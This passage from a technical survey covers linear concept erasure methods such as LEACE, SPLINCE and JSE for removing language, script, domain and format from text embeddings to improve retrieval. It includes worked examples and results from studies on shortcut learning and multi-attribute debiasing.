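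Script can still separate texts after LEACE when a text doesn't follow the usual pairing of language and script. Suppose that embeddings have one number for language and one for script, with English at (0, 0) and Hindi in Devanagari at (1, 1). If the two groups are equally large and both numbers vary equally for other reasons, LEACE moves both groups to (0.5, 0.5). Hindi in Latin letters starts at (1, 0) and stays there. LEACE only moves texts parallel to the line from English to Devanagari Hindi, and (1, 0) already projects onto the midpoint of that line. Its distance from Devanagari Hindi was 1 before the edit and is still 0.71 afterward.

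This would be a serious gap for the Indian health messages that Khullar and colleagues studied, since most of the Hindi ones were in Latin letters. Adding such messages to the fitting data under a single Hindi label would not be enough, because LEACE would match the average of all Hindi texts to the averages of other languages, and the two scripts could still lie on opposite sides of the Hindi average. Serbian is also written in two scripts and has the same problem. Separate labels for each combination of language and script would avoid it.

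Erasing script does not erase language. Five of Kim and colleagues' ten languages use Latin letters (English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish). If we count Japanese writing as a separate script, there are six scripts, so erasing script removes at most five dimensions, while erasing language removes up to nine. LEACE would give the five Latin-script languages combined the same average embedding as each of the other languages, but would leave the differences among those five.

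The same rule applies whenever one attribute's groups nest inside another's. If each newspaper is either local or national, erasing newspaper identity also removes the local/national distinction, while erasing only that distinction leaves differences between individual newspapers. The drawback of merging small sources into broader groups, as Fan and colleagues suggest, is that differences between the sources within each group remain.

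### What rescaling does to the leftovers

Cosine similarity divides each vector by its length, so when an edit shortens the vectors, the components that remain are scaled up. Suppose language accounts for 0.40 of a vector's squared length, domain for 0.30 and meaning for 0.30. Suppose also that there are two languages, represented by opposite components, and likewise two domains. Language then adds 0.40 to a text's similarity with the query if it matches and subtracts 0.40 if it doesn't, while domain adds or subtracts 0.30. Meaning adds 0.30 if the text is on the query's topic and nothing if it isn't.

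Removing language leaves a squared length of 0.60, so rescaling divides the remaining similarity by 0.60.

| Text | Language | Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | Different | Different | −0.40 | 0 |
| Off topic | Different | Same | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| On topic | Same | Different | 0.40 | 0 |
| On topic | Different | Same | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Off topic | Same | Same | 0.70 | 0.50 |

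The edit moves the on-topic text in another language but the same domain from third place to first. But the off-topic text in the second row still ranks above the on-topic text in the first row, and its lead grows from 0.30 to 0.50. Domain now accounts for half of the squared length, up from 30%.

In this example, rescaling alone can't change the order of the results, because every vector shrinks by the same factor. Rescaling does matter if a system returns every text above a fixed score. With a cutoff of 0.40, the off-topic text in the second row passes after rescaling but would fail with its unscaled score of 0.30.

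The third row shows a different kind of damage, which would occur even without rescaling. The on-topic text in the query's language originally ranked above the off-topic text in the second row only because its language matched. Once the language match no longer counts, its different domain puts it below the off-topic text.

Real edits change the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and LEACE can even make a vector longer. In the earlier example, where the formula subtracts 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ from both numbers, a text's vector moves from (−1, 3) to (−3.6, 0.4), and its length grows from 3.2 to 3.6. Because the factors differ, dividing each vector by its own length is not a linear step, and it can bring back the attribute that LEACE removed.

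For example, suppose three German texts are at (1, 1), (1, 1) and (−2, 1) after erasure, and three French texts are at (−1, 1), (−1, 1) and (2, 1). Both groups average (0, 1), so LEACE has nothing left to remove. Scaling every vector to length 1 shrinks the longest ones most. The first coordinate becomes 0.71 or −0.89 for the German texts and −0.71 or 0.89 for the French ones. Its averages are now 0.17 and −0.17, so a linear probe can detect language again. Refitting LEACE on the scaled vectors would make the averages equal again, but it would also make the lengths unequal.

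The effect may often be small. Kiepura and colleagues ranked their edited Swiss summaries by cosine similarity, which includes this rescaling, and the search still improved greatly. An auditor can check for the effect by training the probe on the rescaled vectors, which are what the search compares.

### Whac-a-Mole in trained classifiers

A trained classifier can also get worse on some inputs when it stops using one misleading cue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, cues that predict the label in training but not in later use. They found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others, both on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with controlled shortcuts, and on ImageNet, a large general image collection.

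Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains it with a simplified linear model. Each cue agrees with the correct label in a fixed share of the training data, and the cues are independent once we know the label. A cue that agrees with probability p has strength log(p/(1 − p)), and with enough data, logistic regression simply adds these up. The classifier is right whenever

strength of the real cue + strengths of the shortcuts that agree − strengths of the shortcuts that mislead

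is greater than zero. Training on examples in which a shortcut is random, for instance because someone has swapped the backgrounds of the photographs, makes that shortcut agree half of the time. Its strength is then log 1, or zero, and it drops out of the sum.

Suppose a clinic trains a classifier to flag urgent messages. The wording agrees with the correct label 90% of the time, the language 80% and the channel (text message or email) 95%. Their strengths are 2.20, 1.39 and 2.94. The table shows the sums of these strengths for messages whose wording agrees with the correct label.

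| Misleading shortcuts | Original classifier | Ignores language | Ignores both shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Language | 3.76 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Channel | 0.64 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Language and channel | −2.13 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Making the classifier ignore language improves the worst case from −2.13 to −0.75. But the classifier then starts to misclassify messages in which only the channel is misleading, even though the weight on the channel has not grown, because language had helped the wording outweigh the channel. Alavi proves that ignoring another shortcut never makes the worst case worse in this model, even when some groups do worse.

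It isn't always necessary to ignore every shortcut. If the clinic dealt with the channel and left language alone, the worst case would be 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, and the predictions for all four groups would be correct. The remaining shortcuts only need to have a smaller combined effect than the real cue, so it makes sense to start with the strongest shortcut.

Alavi tested the rule on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. The background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and the watermark 90%. Training with swapped backgrounds raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Dealing with both shortcuts raised accuracy in the worst group to 98.2%.

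On UrbanCars, Alavi also tried Just Train Twice, an older method that gives more weight to examples a first model gets wrong. It removed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds, but widened the gap caused by misleading nearby objects to 16.4 points. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 20.0% to 71.2%.

The losses can be much larger when there are many shortcuts. In a test with pictures of cats and dogs, Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts, such as colored borders, and trained the network to ignore four of them. Accuracy then fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading. In an earlier version with four shortcuts, the simple model also wrongly predicted that learning to ignore another shortcut would not affect groups whose misleading shortcuts the network already ignored. Accuracy on those groups fell by an average of 8.5 points.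 Alavi attributes this to images in which the animal was hard to recognize and the remaining shortcuts had been supplying the right answer.

Almost all of this evidence comes from images and a simplified model in which the cues don't interact. *MiMu* (2025), which describes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in image and text models, calls the effect of such interactions unknown. One of its hypotheses is that adding a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one, which the additive rule does not predict. Alavi also ran a small text test on whether one sentence follows from another. Training on 12 kinds of rewritten sentences raised accuracy on a difficult test set from 59.0% to 64.7%. The scores are reported only for the whole test set, so accuracy may have fallen on some kinds of sentences.

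Erasing an attribute from embeddings also differs from randomizing it in training. In Alavi's model, randomizing language doesn't change the strength of the wording cue. LEACE removes everything that covaries with the language labels, so if the clinic's urgent messages are mostly in one language, it removes part of the real cue for urgency along with the language.

### What embedding studies measure directly

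Studies of text embeddings have mostly measured the attribute they removed. Kim and colleagues name script, domain and formatting as attributes that may remain after their sparse autoencoder edit removes language, but they don't measure any of them. Their collections would make these attributes difficult to measure. Every passage appears in every language, so domain doesn't vary with language. Each language appears in a single script, so a probe can't fully separate script from language.

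The team rebuilt embeddings from only the features that the edit switches off. On a two-dimensional map, texts in the same language formed clear groups, often sharper than in the original embeddings, so those features contain enough information to identify the language. Some of that information may reflect script rather than language, which would help to explain why languages with distinctive scripts tended to gain most from the edit. A test with Serbian in two scripts, or Hindi in Latin letters, could check this.

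Fan and colleagues describe similarity as a sum, and the term for unlabelled attributes, u₀·u₁, remains in an altered form after LEACE. They say it is unclear whether LEACE makes the resulting bias larger or smaller. The bias could grow, as in the rescaling example, or shrink, as in the case of correlated attributes.

Their search results are consistent with such a bias. After they erased the source, E5-large still ranked a wrong text first for 62% of the LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries. Among the individual summaries they examined, the edit made the largest change to short ones that dealt mainly with the legal ruling and the smallest to those that also covered the facts, the wider context and quotations. Fan and colleagues conclude that LEACE helps less when relevance depends on how a text combines and frames such material. They did not test how many of the remaining errors come from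 length, style or other unlabelled attributes.

Kiepura and colleagues likewise studied only language and source, and list genre, writing style and author identity as open questions. They also did not examine what happens when the erased attribute is correlated with meaning. Their Swiss court summaries and Swiss laws, which they analyzed separately, could be used to test directly for leftover domain information. Someone could pool the two collections, erase language, and measure how well a probe distinguishes court summaries from laws before and after erasure, and how often a search for a court summary or a law returns irrelevant texts of the same kind.

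## Removing several labelled attributes together

Suppose an archive labels each text with one of ten languages, one of five domains and one of four file formats, and all three attributes distort its search results. The archive could fit LEACE once with all the labels side by side (stacked labels), erase the attributes one after another, or give every combination, such as German court decisions in HTML, its own label. These approaches differ in what they remove and in how much of the embedding is lost in the process.

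### Stacked labels

The labels given to LEACE can describe different attributes. Each text in the archive can have 19 labels: ten for language, five for domain and four for format. A German court decision in HTML has a 1 for German, court decisions and HTML, and a 0 for every other label. LEACE then finds the smallest edit that maps all 19 cross-covariance vectors to zero. The theorem in *LEACE* implies that linear probes can't detect language, domain or format after this edit.

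The edit removes at most 16 dimensions. The ten language labels of any text add up to 1, so their cross-covariance vectors add up to zero, and the tenth follows from the other nine. Domain and format each lose one dimension in the same way, which leaves 9 + 4 + 3 = 16. The total is smaller if one attribute determines another. For example, if every domain used only one format, erasing domain would also erase format, and the total would be 13.

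### One attribute after another

An archive that erased language last year may receive domain labels this year. Let P be the matrix that erases language, and let a and d be the cross-covariance vectors of language and domain, with two groups each to keep the notation short. The edited embeddings have covariance Pd with domain. If the archive fits a second eraser, R, on these edited embeddings, R maps Pd to zero, and both attributes are gone:

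RPa = R0 = 0 and RPd = R(Pd) = 0.

Now suppose that someone fits a domain eraser, Q, on the raw embeddings instead, and applies it after P. Then Qd = 0. LEACE subtracts multiples of a, so Pd = d − ca for some number c, and

QPa = Q0 = 0, but QPd = Qd − cQa = −cQa.

This is zero only if a and d are at right angles after whitening (which makes c zero) or lie on the same line (which makes Qa zero). In all other cases, domain remains in the embeddings even though it was erased last.

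For example, let the embeddings have two uncorrelated numbers with a variance of 1, and let a be (1, 0) and d be (0.6, 0.8). P sets the first number to zero, so a text at (x₁, x₂) moves to (0, x₂). Q then moves it to (−0.48x₂, 0.36x₂), which is 60% as long and points in a different direction. A linear probe can undo both changes, so Q removes none of the information about domain that P left. An eraser fitted on the output of P would have used the covariance (0, 0.8) and removed the second number. The mistake affects search less than it affects a probe, because the shrinking cuts this component's contribution to a dot product to 36%. That contribution gets smaller as the angle between a and d approaches a right angle.

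*LEACE* describes a similar mistake in erasing an attribute from every layer of a language model, which is to fit each layer's eraser separately on the unedited model. Editing an early layer changes the input to later layers, so these erasers may fail when applied together. *LEACE* therefore fits them in layer order, each with the earlier edits already applied.

The order of removal doesn't matter if LEACE is refitted after each removal. In effect, LEACE makes the best linear prediction of each label from the embedding, then subtracts the part of the embedding that varies with those predictions. Subtracting the language part and then whatever remains of the domain part removes the same total as subtracting both at once, so sequential and stacked LEACE give identical embeddings, provided they use the same texts and nothing rescales the vectors between steps.

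With other methods, the order in which attributes are removed can affect the result. Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, removed gender, race and religion from single-word vectors with an older method, which projects out directions derived from word lists and rescales the vectors. They therefore tried every order and reported the best.

### Labels for every combination

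Stacked labels can miss a difference that depends on two attributes together. Suppose four equally large groups of texts have these averages on one number of the embedding:

| | Court decisions | News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| French | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two languages have the same average on this number, and so do the two domains, so stacked LEACE does not change it. But among court decisions alone, the number still distinguishes the languages, a pattern statisticians call an interaction. On this number, a German court decision has a similarity of 1 with other German court decisions and −1 with French ones, so same-language crowding persists when searching court decisions.

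When each of the four groups has its own label, LEACE makes all four averages equal. This erases language and domain, which are broader groupings of the same four groups. It removes up to three dimensions, compared with two for stacking the language and domain labels.

The difference grows quickly with more groups. The archive has 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 combinations, which take as many as 199 dimensions. A compromise is to label every pair of attributes (language with domain, language with format, and domain with format) but not all three together. This adds 9 × 4 + 9 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 75 dimensions to the 16 for stacking.

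| Labels | Most dimensions removed | Share of a 384-dimensional embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 9 | 2% |
| Language, domain and format, stacked | 16 | 4% |
| Every pair of attributes | 91 | 24% |
| Every combination of all three | 199 | 52% |

The number of dimensions removed is only a rough guide to the damage. *LEACE* compares erasing parts of speech from a language model with erasing the same number of random directions at each layer. Random erasure left the prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at 0.69 bits per byte, while erasing parts of speech raised it to 1.73. An archive could use the same control. If search gets worse after stacked erasure but not after removing 16 random dimensions, the erased directions contained information that search was using.

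### Rare combinations and missing labels

With 200 combinations, many will have few texts. If the archive fits LEACE on 10,000 texts spread evenly, each combination has 50, and the error in its average is about 14% of the usual variation between texts. For a combination with only five texts, the error is about 45%. LEACE treats this error as part of the attribute.

Even if the labels had nothing to do with the texts, chance would produce small covariances with all 200 of them, so LEACE would remove 199 dimensions and, on average, about 52% of the variance in a 384-dimensional embedding. With stacked labels, it would remove about 4%. It therefore makes sense to start with stacking, then test on new texts whether a probe can still identify the combinations, and add labels only for combinations that the probe identifies and that affect the search. Merging rare combinations also helps.

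Some combinations may not occur in the archive at all. If it has no French court decisions in JSON, neither combination labels nor stacked labels give a guarantee about the first one that arrives. Stacked labels will still work well if the effects of language, domain and format are additive, because each effect can be estimated from other texts.

Stacking also handles missing labels better. The cross-covariance for each attribute requires only texts with a known value for that attribute, so the archive can use partly labelled texts, whereas a combination label requires all three attributes to be known. With partly labelled texts, however, the guarantee for each attribute covers only the kind of text that had that label. If only court decisions have format labels, LEACE equalizes the formats among court decisions, but HTML news may still differ from plain-text news. Treating "unknown" as a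 fifth format is risky because LEACE would also erase whatever else distinguishes unlabelled texts, such as their age or topic.

Software can assign many of the labels, but it makes mistakes. Random mistakes are fairly harmless for LEACE. If a binary label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the text, its covariance with the embedding shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e but keeps its direction, so LEACE removes the same direction as it would with correct labels. Mistakes that depend on the text are worse because they can change that direction. For example, if a language detector labels short German messages as English, the language direction picks up a component for length.

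### Tests with several attributes at once

*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested separate and combined labels with a hate speech classifier on about 33,000 tweets. The labels were the tweet author's gender, age, location and race, each divided into two groups, and the study kept only tweets with all four labels. It compared three sets of labels: the four attributes separately, the 16 combinations of all four, and 80 groups that also include broader ones, such as women or older women.

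They erased these with INLP, which trains probes in rounds and removes the directions found in each round. With 80 groups, each round removed 80 dimensions, and the classifier's performance collapsed after four rounds. The team solved this by removing only the main direction shared by the 80 probes in each round. LEACE would avoid the problem because each of the 80 groups is a union of some of the 16 combinations, so erasing all the groups would remove at most 15 dimensions.

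For each of the 80 groups, the team compared the share of hateful tweets that the classifier detected with the share it detected overall. The table shows the average and largest gaps for the fairest settings that lowered the classifier's F-score (which penalizes both missed hate speech and false alarms) by at most 10% on the tuning data.

| Labels used for erasure | F-score | Average gap | Largest gap |
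|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| Four separate attributes | 0.732 | 0.076 | 0.242 |
| 16 combinations | 0.736 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| 80 groups | 0.737 | 0.054 | 0.199 |

Here the more detailed labels reduced the average gap without any extra loss. But when the team allowed a loss of only 5%, separate labels had the smallest average gap (0.079, compared with 0.083 and 0.086), and using the 80 groups raised the largest gap to 0.453, worse than with no erasure. The largest gap is a noisy measure because it depends on a single group, and some groups in the 5,000 test tweets must be small.

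In a second test, a classifier distinguished biographies of nurses from those of surgeons, and the team erased gender and whether the person lived in a wealthy country. The average gap was 0.100 without erasure and 0.087 to 0.090 with it, and using detailed labels made almost no difference. In both tests, training the classifier with explicit limits on the gaps worked better than erasure. On the tweets, this reduced the average gap to between 0.031 and 0.047 with a similar loss of F-score. However, such limits only help a classifier trained for one task, not a search engine.

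In *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022) tried to remove age and gender together with a nonlinear method called FaRM. It retrains the encoder for a task and adds a penalty based on how spread out the vectors are, measured by the number of bits needed to store them at a fixed precision. The penalty is zero when each group is as spread out as the whole collection, so reducing it makes the groups overlap. One version sums a separate penalty for each attribute. The other merges the labels, so that each text belongs half to its age group and half to its gender group.

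The task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. A neural network was then used to predict the author's age, gender, or both together from the vectors. In the last three columns, 0 means the network did no better than always guessing the most common group.

| Method | Task score (F1) | Age | Gender | Age and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained only on the task | 88.6 | 14.9 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
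| AdS, an earlier method | 88.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
| FaRM, separate penalties | 87.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| FaRM, merged labels | 86.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AdS nearly hid age and gender individually but left their combination easier to recover, as the example with German and French texts would predict. The columns aren't quite comparable, because the combination has four groups and each attribute has only two. FaRM hid the combination without using labels for it.

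FaRM's penalty does not guarantee this, however. In the German and French example, each language and each domain contains both 1 and −1 and is as spread out as the whole collection. The penalty is therefore already zero, and minimizing it would not require any change. The combination probably disappeared from the tweets because the encoder only had to keep what the task needs, and retraining discarded much of the rest. For a search engine, that loss would outweigh the benefit of removing the attributes. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also tested a version without a task on biographies, with gender as the only attribute. A network's accuracy at recovering gender fell from 99.6% to 55.6%, but accuracy at predicting profession also fell, from 80.9% to 55.8%.

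FaRM was also tested with random errors in the labels. The version without a task left more of the attribute in place as the error rate rose, but the version with a task still removed it at high error rates.

*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor, KRaM, that can use more general labels. It describes the method as pushing apart texts with similar labels while keeping the total spread roughly constant. An archive could define similarity as the number of attributes two texts share. A rare combination of attributes would then benefit from texts that match it on language and domain, or on domain and format.

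Both joint tests concern authors' demographic attributes, which may behave differently from script or format. Later experiments remove attributes closer to script and format, but only one at a time. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, removed language from averaged token vectors. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, removed the trace of two exclamation marks, which are close to formatting. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared erasure methods broadly but also erased a single attribute from each dataset.

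The Swiss court summaries and laws that Kiepura and colleagues used would suit a test of removing language, document type and format together. The texts exist in three languages, and software could save each one in four formats, which would fill all 24 combinations. Stacking would remove at most six dimensions and combination labels at most 23, so the two approaches would be easy to compare on search.

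### Keeping a meaning that overlaps with the attribute

Suppose most of the archive's court texts are about law and most of its other texts are not. Erasing whether a text comes from a court then also erases part of the distinction between legal and other topics, which users need. Let C be 1 for court texts and −1 for others, and let D be 1 for texts about law and −1 for others, with a correlation r of 0.9 between C and D. In the noise-free model used earlier for language and domain, LEACE leaves only D − rC, the part of the topic that the source doesn't predict.

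SPLINCE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters called SPLICE in an early version, adds a constraint to protect the topic. Like LEACE, it makes the smallest edit P that erases the attribute, but P must also leave the topic's cross-covariance vectors exactly as they were. In the noise-free model, the result is

(D − rC)/(1 − r²) × the topic's cross-covariance vector.

Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE), the method from the 2024 paper, estimates separate directions for source and topic and removes only those for source. If the estimated directions are correct, JSE leaves D unchanged. After each edit, the texts in this model lie on a single line, and the table shows their positions along it.

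| Text | Share of collection | LEACE | SPLINCE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court text about law | 47.5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Court text, other topic | 2.5% | −1.9 | −10 | −1 |
| Other source, about law | 2.5% | 1.9 | 10 | 1 |
| Other source, other topic | 47.5% | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1 |

SPLINCE's positions are those of LEACE multiplied by 1/(1 − r²), or about 5.3. Their correlations with topic and source are therefore the same, and SPLINCE recovers no information that LEACE loses. It restores the strength of the topic signal by moving the few texts that break the usual pattern very far out. The effect would be less extreme in real embeddings, which contain noise and other information, but Holstege and his co-authors warn that SPLINCE can distort the embeddings because it prioritizes preserving the topic's covariance over keeping the edit small.

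They prove that a new linear classifier trained on the edited embeddings makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE, because it can undo any stretching by adjusting its weights. The choice between the two methods matters when training penalizes large weights, as is common, or when nobody retrains the classifier. A search engine compares the vectors as they are, so the stretching would affect it too, but the experiments don't cover search.

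The two constraints conflict when the topic's cross-covariance vector lies in the span of the attribute's, because P would have to map the same vector both to zero and to itself. In the example, this happens when r = 1, meaning every court text is about law and no other text is. Stretching becomes a problem before r reaches 1, with a factor of 50 at r = 0.99. With many labels, a conflict can be unavoidable. If combination labels take 199 of 384 dimensions, 185 remain, but protecting 187 topics generally takes 186. The two sets of directions must then overlap, so SPLINCE has no solution. Stacked labels would leave room for 369 topics, though protecting that many would probably require a lot of stretching.

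To test SPLINCE on language, Holstege and colleagues trained a multilingual E5 model to detect toxic comments in English, German and French. They varied how strongly language predicted toxicity. In one setting, 90% of the English comments were toxic but only 10% of the others. They then erased language, retrained the last layer with a penalty on large weights, and tested the model on comments where language and toxicity were unrelated. The stronger the relationship in training, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE, both overall and in the worst group.

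Biographies showed the same pattern when gender strongly predicted whether someone was a professor. At the strongest setting, LEACE left only 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the professor label, while SPLINCE kept all of it. But on the full set of 28 professions, where the relationship with gender is probably weaker, the methods were almost equal, and accuracy without retraining was 81.1% after both.

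In a language model, SPLINCE sometimes strengthened the information it was meant to preserve. The experiment removed gender stereotypes (plumbers are men) while protecting factual gender (a waitress is a woman). In Llama 2 7B, one unit of factual maleness originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE preserved factual gender information better than LEACE, but it still changed the model's behavior.

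Pont and Garth found almost no difference between SPLINCE and LEACE in worst-group accuracy after erasure. They used unchanged BERT embeddings for three text datasets and image features for a fourth. The two methods had identical scores on three datasets (13.7%, 50.5% and 52.6%) and nearly identical ones on biographies (59.0% for SPLINCE and 59.5% for LEACE).

Separating the attribute from the task before erasing it helped much more. Pont and Garth train a transformation of the embeddings, using labels for both, so that erasing the attribute removes less of the information a probe needs for the task. With this step, worst-group accuracy after LEACE rose from 13.7% to 74.5% on the images of waterbirds and landbirds, and from 50.5% to 58.0% on tweets. The average gain across seven erasure methods was 21.9 points. This suggests that much of the damage comes from the attribute and the task sharing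 directions, which no linear eraser can fix afterwards. However, the step needs task labels, and its effect on search is unknown.

### Separate directions for attribute and task

JSE trains two linear classifiers at the same time, one for the attribute and one for the task, and requires their directions to be at right angles. A single pair of directions is rarely enough, because the attribute's direction may still contain part of the task. The method therefore uses two nested loops:

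1. The inner loop trains the pair of classifiers, removes the task direction from a working copy of the embeddings, and trains a new pair on what remains. It repeats this until it finds no further task direction. The last attribute direction should then be free of task information.
2. The outer loop removes that attribute direction from the embeddings and starts the inner loop again. It stops when it finds no further attribute direction.

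Statistical tests determine when to stop. A direction counts as an attribute direction only if it predicts the attribute better than always guessing the more common group, and better than it predicts the task. The corresponding rules apply to task directions. INLP uses only a rule like the first, so if court texts are mostly about law, it will keep removing directions that mainly represent the topic as long as they help predict the source.

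JSE assumes that attribute and task occupy perpendicular directions, though the two may still be correlated, as in the court-text example. If source and topic share a direction, JSE assigns it to whichever label that direction predicts better. Holstege and colleagues argue that large embeddings usually have enough perpendicular directions to cover most of both.

JSE's main drawback is that it lacks the guarantee that LEACE and SPLINCE provide. In the example, JSE leaves the topic untouched, so anyone who knows the topic can still guess the source correctly 95% of the time. This may be the right result for search, since users looking for legal texts want those texts to have similar embeddings, but it would be unacceptable if the purpose were to hide the source.

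The team tested JSE on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, where the task was to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first and the attribute was whether the second sentence ended in "!!". They varied how often the exclamation marks appeared with contradictions, trained BERT on the pairs, and reduced its first-token vectors to 100 dimensions before erasing the attribute. On test pairs where the marks carried no information about the answer, JSE did about as well as LEACE. On two image collections it did better than LEACE, especially when attribute and task were strongly correlated. The team suspects that training had mixed attribute and task in BERT's vectors, which would violate the assumption that their directions are at right angles.

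Another experiment on MultiNLI trained BERT only on pairs without exclamation marks, so that the model would not learn to use them. The team then fitted each erasure method on pairs with and without the marks. Erasing the marks should not affect such a model, yet every method except JSE reduced its accuracy, and the loss grew with the correlation in the fitting data. This is good evidence that the other methods remove some task information. It is weaker evidence that JSE removes the exclamation marks, because a method that removed nothing would also have preserved accuracy.

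The published version of JSE handles one attribute and one task, each with two groups. To use it, the archive would have to extend it to ten languages, five domains and four formats, and would also need topic labels. SPLINCE accepts stacked labels directly, so if the archive has topic labels, it can add SPLINCE's constraint to the 16-dimensional edit and check on held-out queries whether search improves.

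## Removing attributes that have no labels

Many collections have no usable labels. Someone may have merged the files years ago without recording their sources, and archives rarely label texts by script or layout. Without labels, researchers can look for groups in the embeddings, though these may not match the attribute. They can also collect texts that have the same meaning in different languages, scripts or formats, and measure how their embeddings differ. Experiments that use only the embeddings cover language and source. Experiments with matching texts also cover script and style, but barely cover formatting.

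### Looking for groups in the embeddings

Kiepura and colleagues compared three methods that need no labels for language or source. The simplest is to delete the first principal component, or the first few. This works if the attribute is the largest source of variation.

Another method, k-means LEACE, sorts the embeddings into clusters and uses these as the labels for LEACE. The team tried two to six clusters, and eight, and kept the number for which texts were closest to their own cluster relative to the next nearest one. If the clusters match the languages exactly, the edit is the same as with true labels, because LEACE depends only on which texts are grouped together.

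The third method, called SAE-LEACE, trains a sparse autoencoder with 3,072 features, at most 32 of which are active for any text. It picks the 32 features whose activity best predicts a text's k-means cluster. Each feature has a direction in the embedding space, and the dot products of a text's embedding with these 32 directions serve as its labels. LEACE then uses the labels to remove 32 dimensions.

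The table shows Recall@10 on texts that the team did not use for fitting.

| Collection and model | Original | First component deleted | k-means LEACE | SAE-LEACE | LEACE with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries, E5-small | 0.492 | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.916 | 0.969 |
| Swiss laws, E5-small | 0.784 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.981 |
| News in four languages, E5-small | 0.597 | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
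| US cases from three sources, E5-small | 0.626 | 0.721 | 0.787 | 0.770 | 0.800 |
| US cases from three sources, MiniLM | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.749 |

On both Swiss collections, k-means found the three languages without being given the number of languages, so LEACE worked as well with its clusters as with the true labels. The clusters worked nearly as well as the true labels on the collection of senators' tweets and bill summaries, where a linear probe for the source had an AUC of 0.612 after LEACE with k-means clusters and 0.609 after LEACE with true labels. That collection has no search or clustering test, so the result shows only that the source became hard to detect.

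Removal without labels failed most clearly for MiniLM on the US cases. Deleting the first component left the AUC for source unchanged at 0.986. K-means LEACE lowered it only to 0.950, while LEACE with the true labels lowered it to 0.611.

### Too few dimensions, or the wrong ones

An edit can fail because it removes too little. The average embeddings of three languages differ along two directions, so deleting one component can't make them equal. On the Swiss court summaries, deleting the first component still left the AUC for language at 0.906. Deleting the second as well lowered it to 0.634 and raised Recall@10 from 0.897 to 0.968, almost the supervised result. These two components contained 99% of the directions that LEACE would remove with true labels, so the first deletion removed too few of the right directions.

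The problem with MiniLM on the US cases is instead that its clusters don't match the sources. For the cases from Oyez and LexisNexis, k-means selected two clusters, the correct number, with both E5-small and MiniLM. But when Kiepura and colleagues compared the clusters with the true sources, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, E5-small scored 0.85 and MiniLM about 0. MiniLM's clusters reflect something else, perhaps the subjects of the cases, so removing the difference between them leaves the source in place. Deleting more components doesn't fully solve this problem. On the US cases from three sources, even the broadest edits left the source easier to detect than LEACE with true labels did.

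The outcome depends on the model as well as the collection. The team repeated the comparison with ten models:

| Collection | Models whose clusters match the attribute | Change in Recall@10 with k-means LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries, German and French | All ten (0.98 or higher) | +0.065 to +0.645 |
| US cases, Oyez and LexisNexis | Three E5 models (0.64 to 0.88) | +0.121 to +0.158 |
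| US cases, Oyez and LexisNexis | None of the other seven (0.01 or lower) | −0.010 to +0.003 |

The same split appears in the principal components. The first component contained at least 94% of the source direction in the three E5 models and at most 15% in the other seven. This helps explain why Fan and colleagues found that deleting the first component of the US cases worked for most of the E5 comparisons but not reliably for other models. Success on one collection also doesn't guarantee success on another. Nomic-v2's clusters matched the languages of the German and French court summaries almost perfectly but were unrelated to the languages of the Swiss laws.

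When the clusters were wrong, search on the US cases hardly got worse, because one mistaken direction is a small part of an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. The larger risk is that the archive's staff believe they have removed the source when they haven't. Without labels, they can't measure how well the clusters match the attribute. Labelling a few hundred texts by hand would be enough for a rough check, and would also let them test the search results.

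### What the sparse autoencoder adds

SAE-LEACE often hides the attribute better than deleting one component does, but it also changes the embeddings much more. To separate these effects, Kiepura and colleagues measured the average squared distance that SAE-LEACE moved the embeddings, which was 30% to 42% of their total variance. They then deleted just enough principal components to change the embeddings equally, which took 18 to 23 components.

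| Collection and model | AUC, SAE-LEACE | AUC, components | Utility, SAE-LEACE | Utility, components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries, E5-small | 0.616 | 0.600 | 0.914 | 0.882 |
| Swiss laws, E5-small | 0.674 | 0.665 | 0.939 | 0.926 |
| News in four languages, E5-small | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| US cases, E5-small | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
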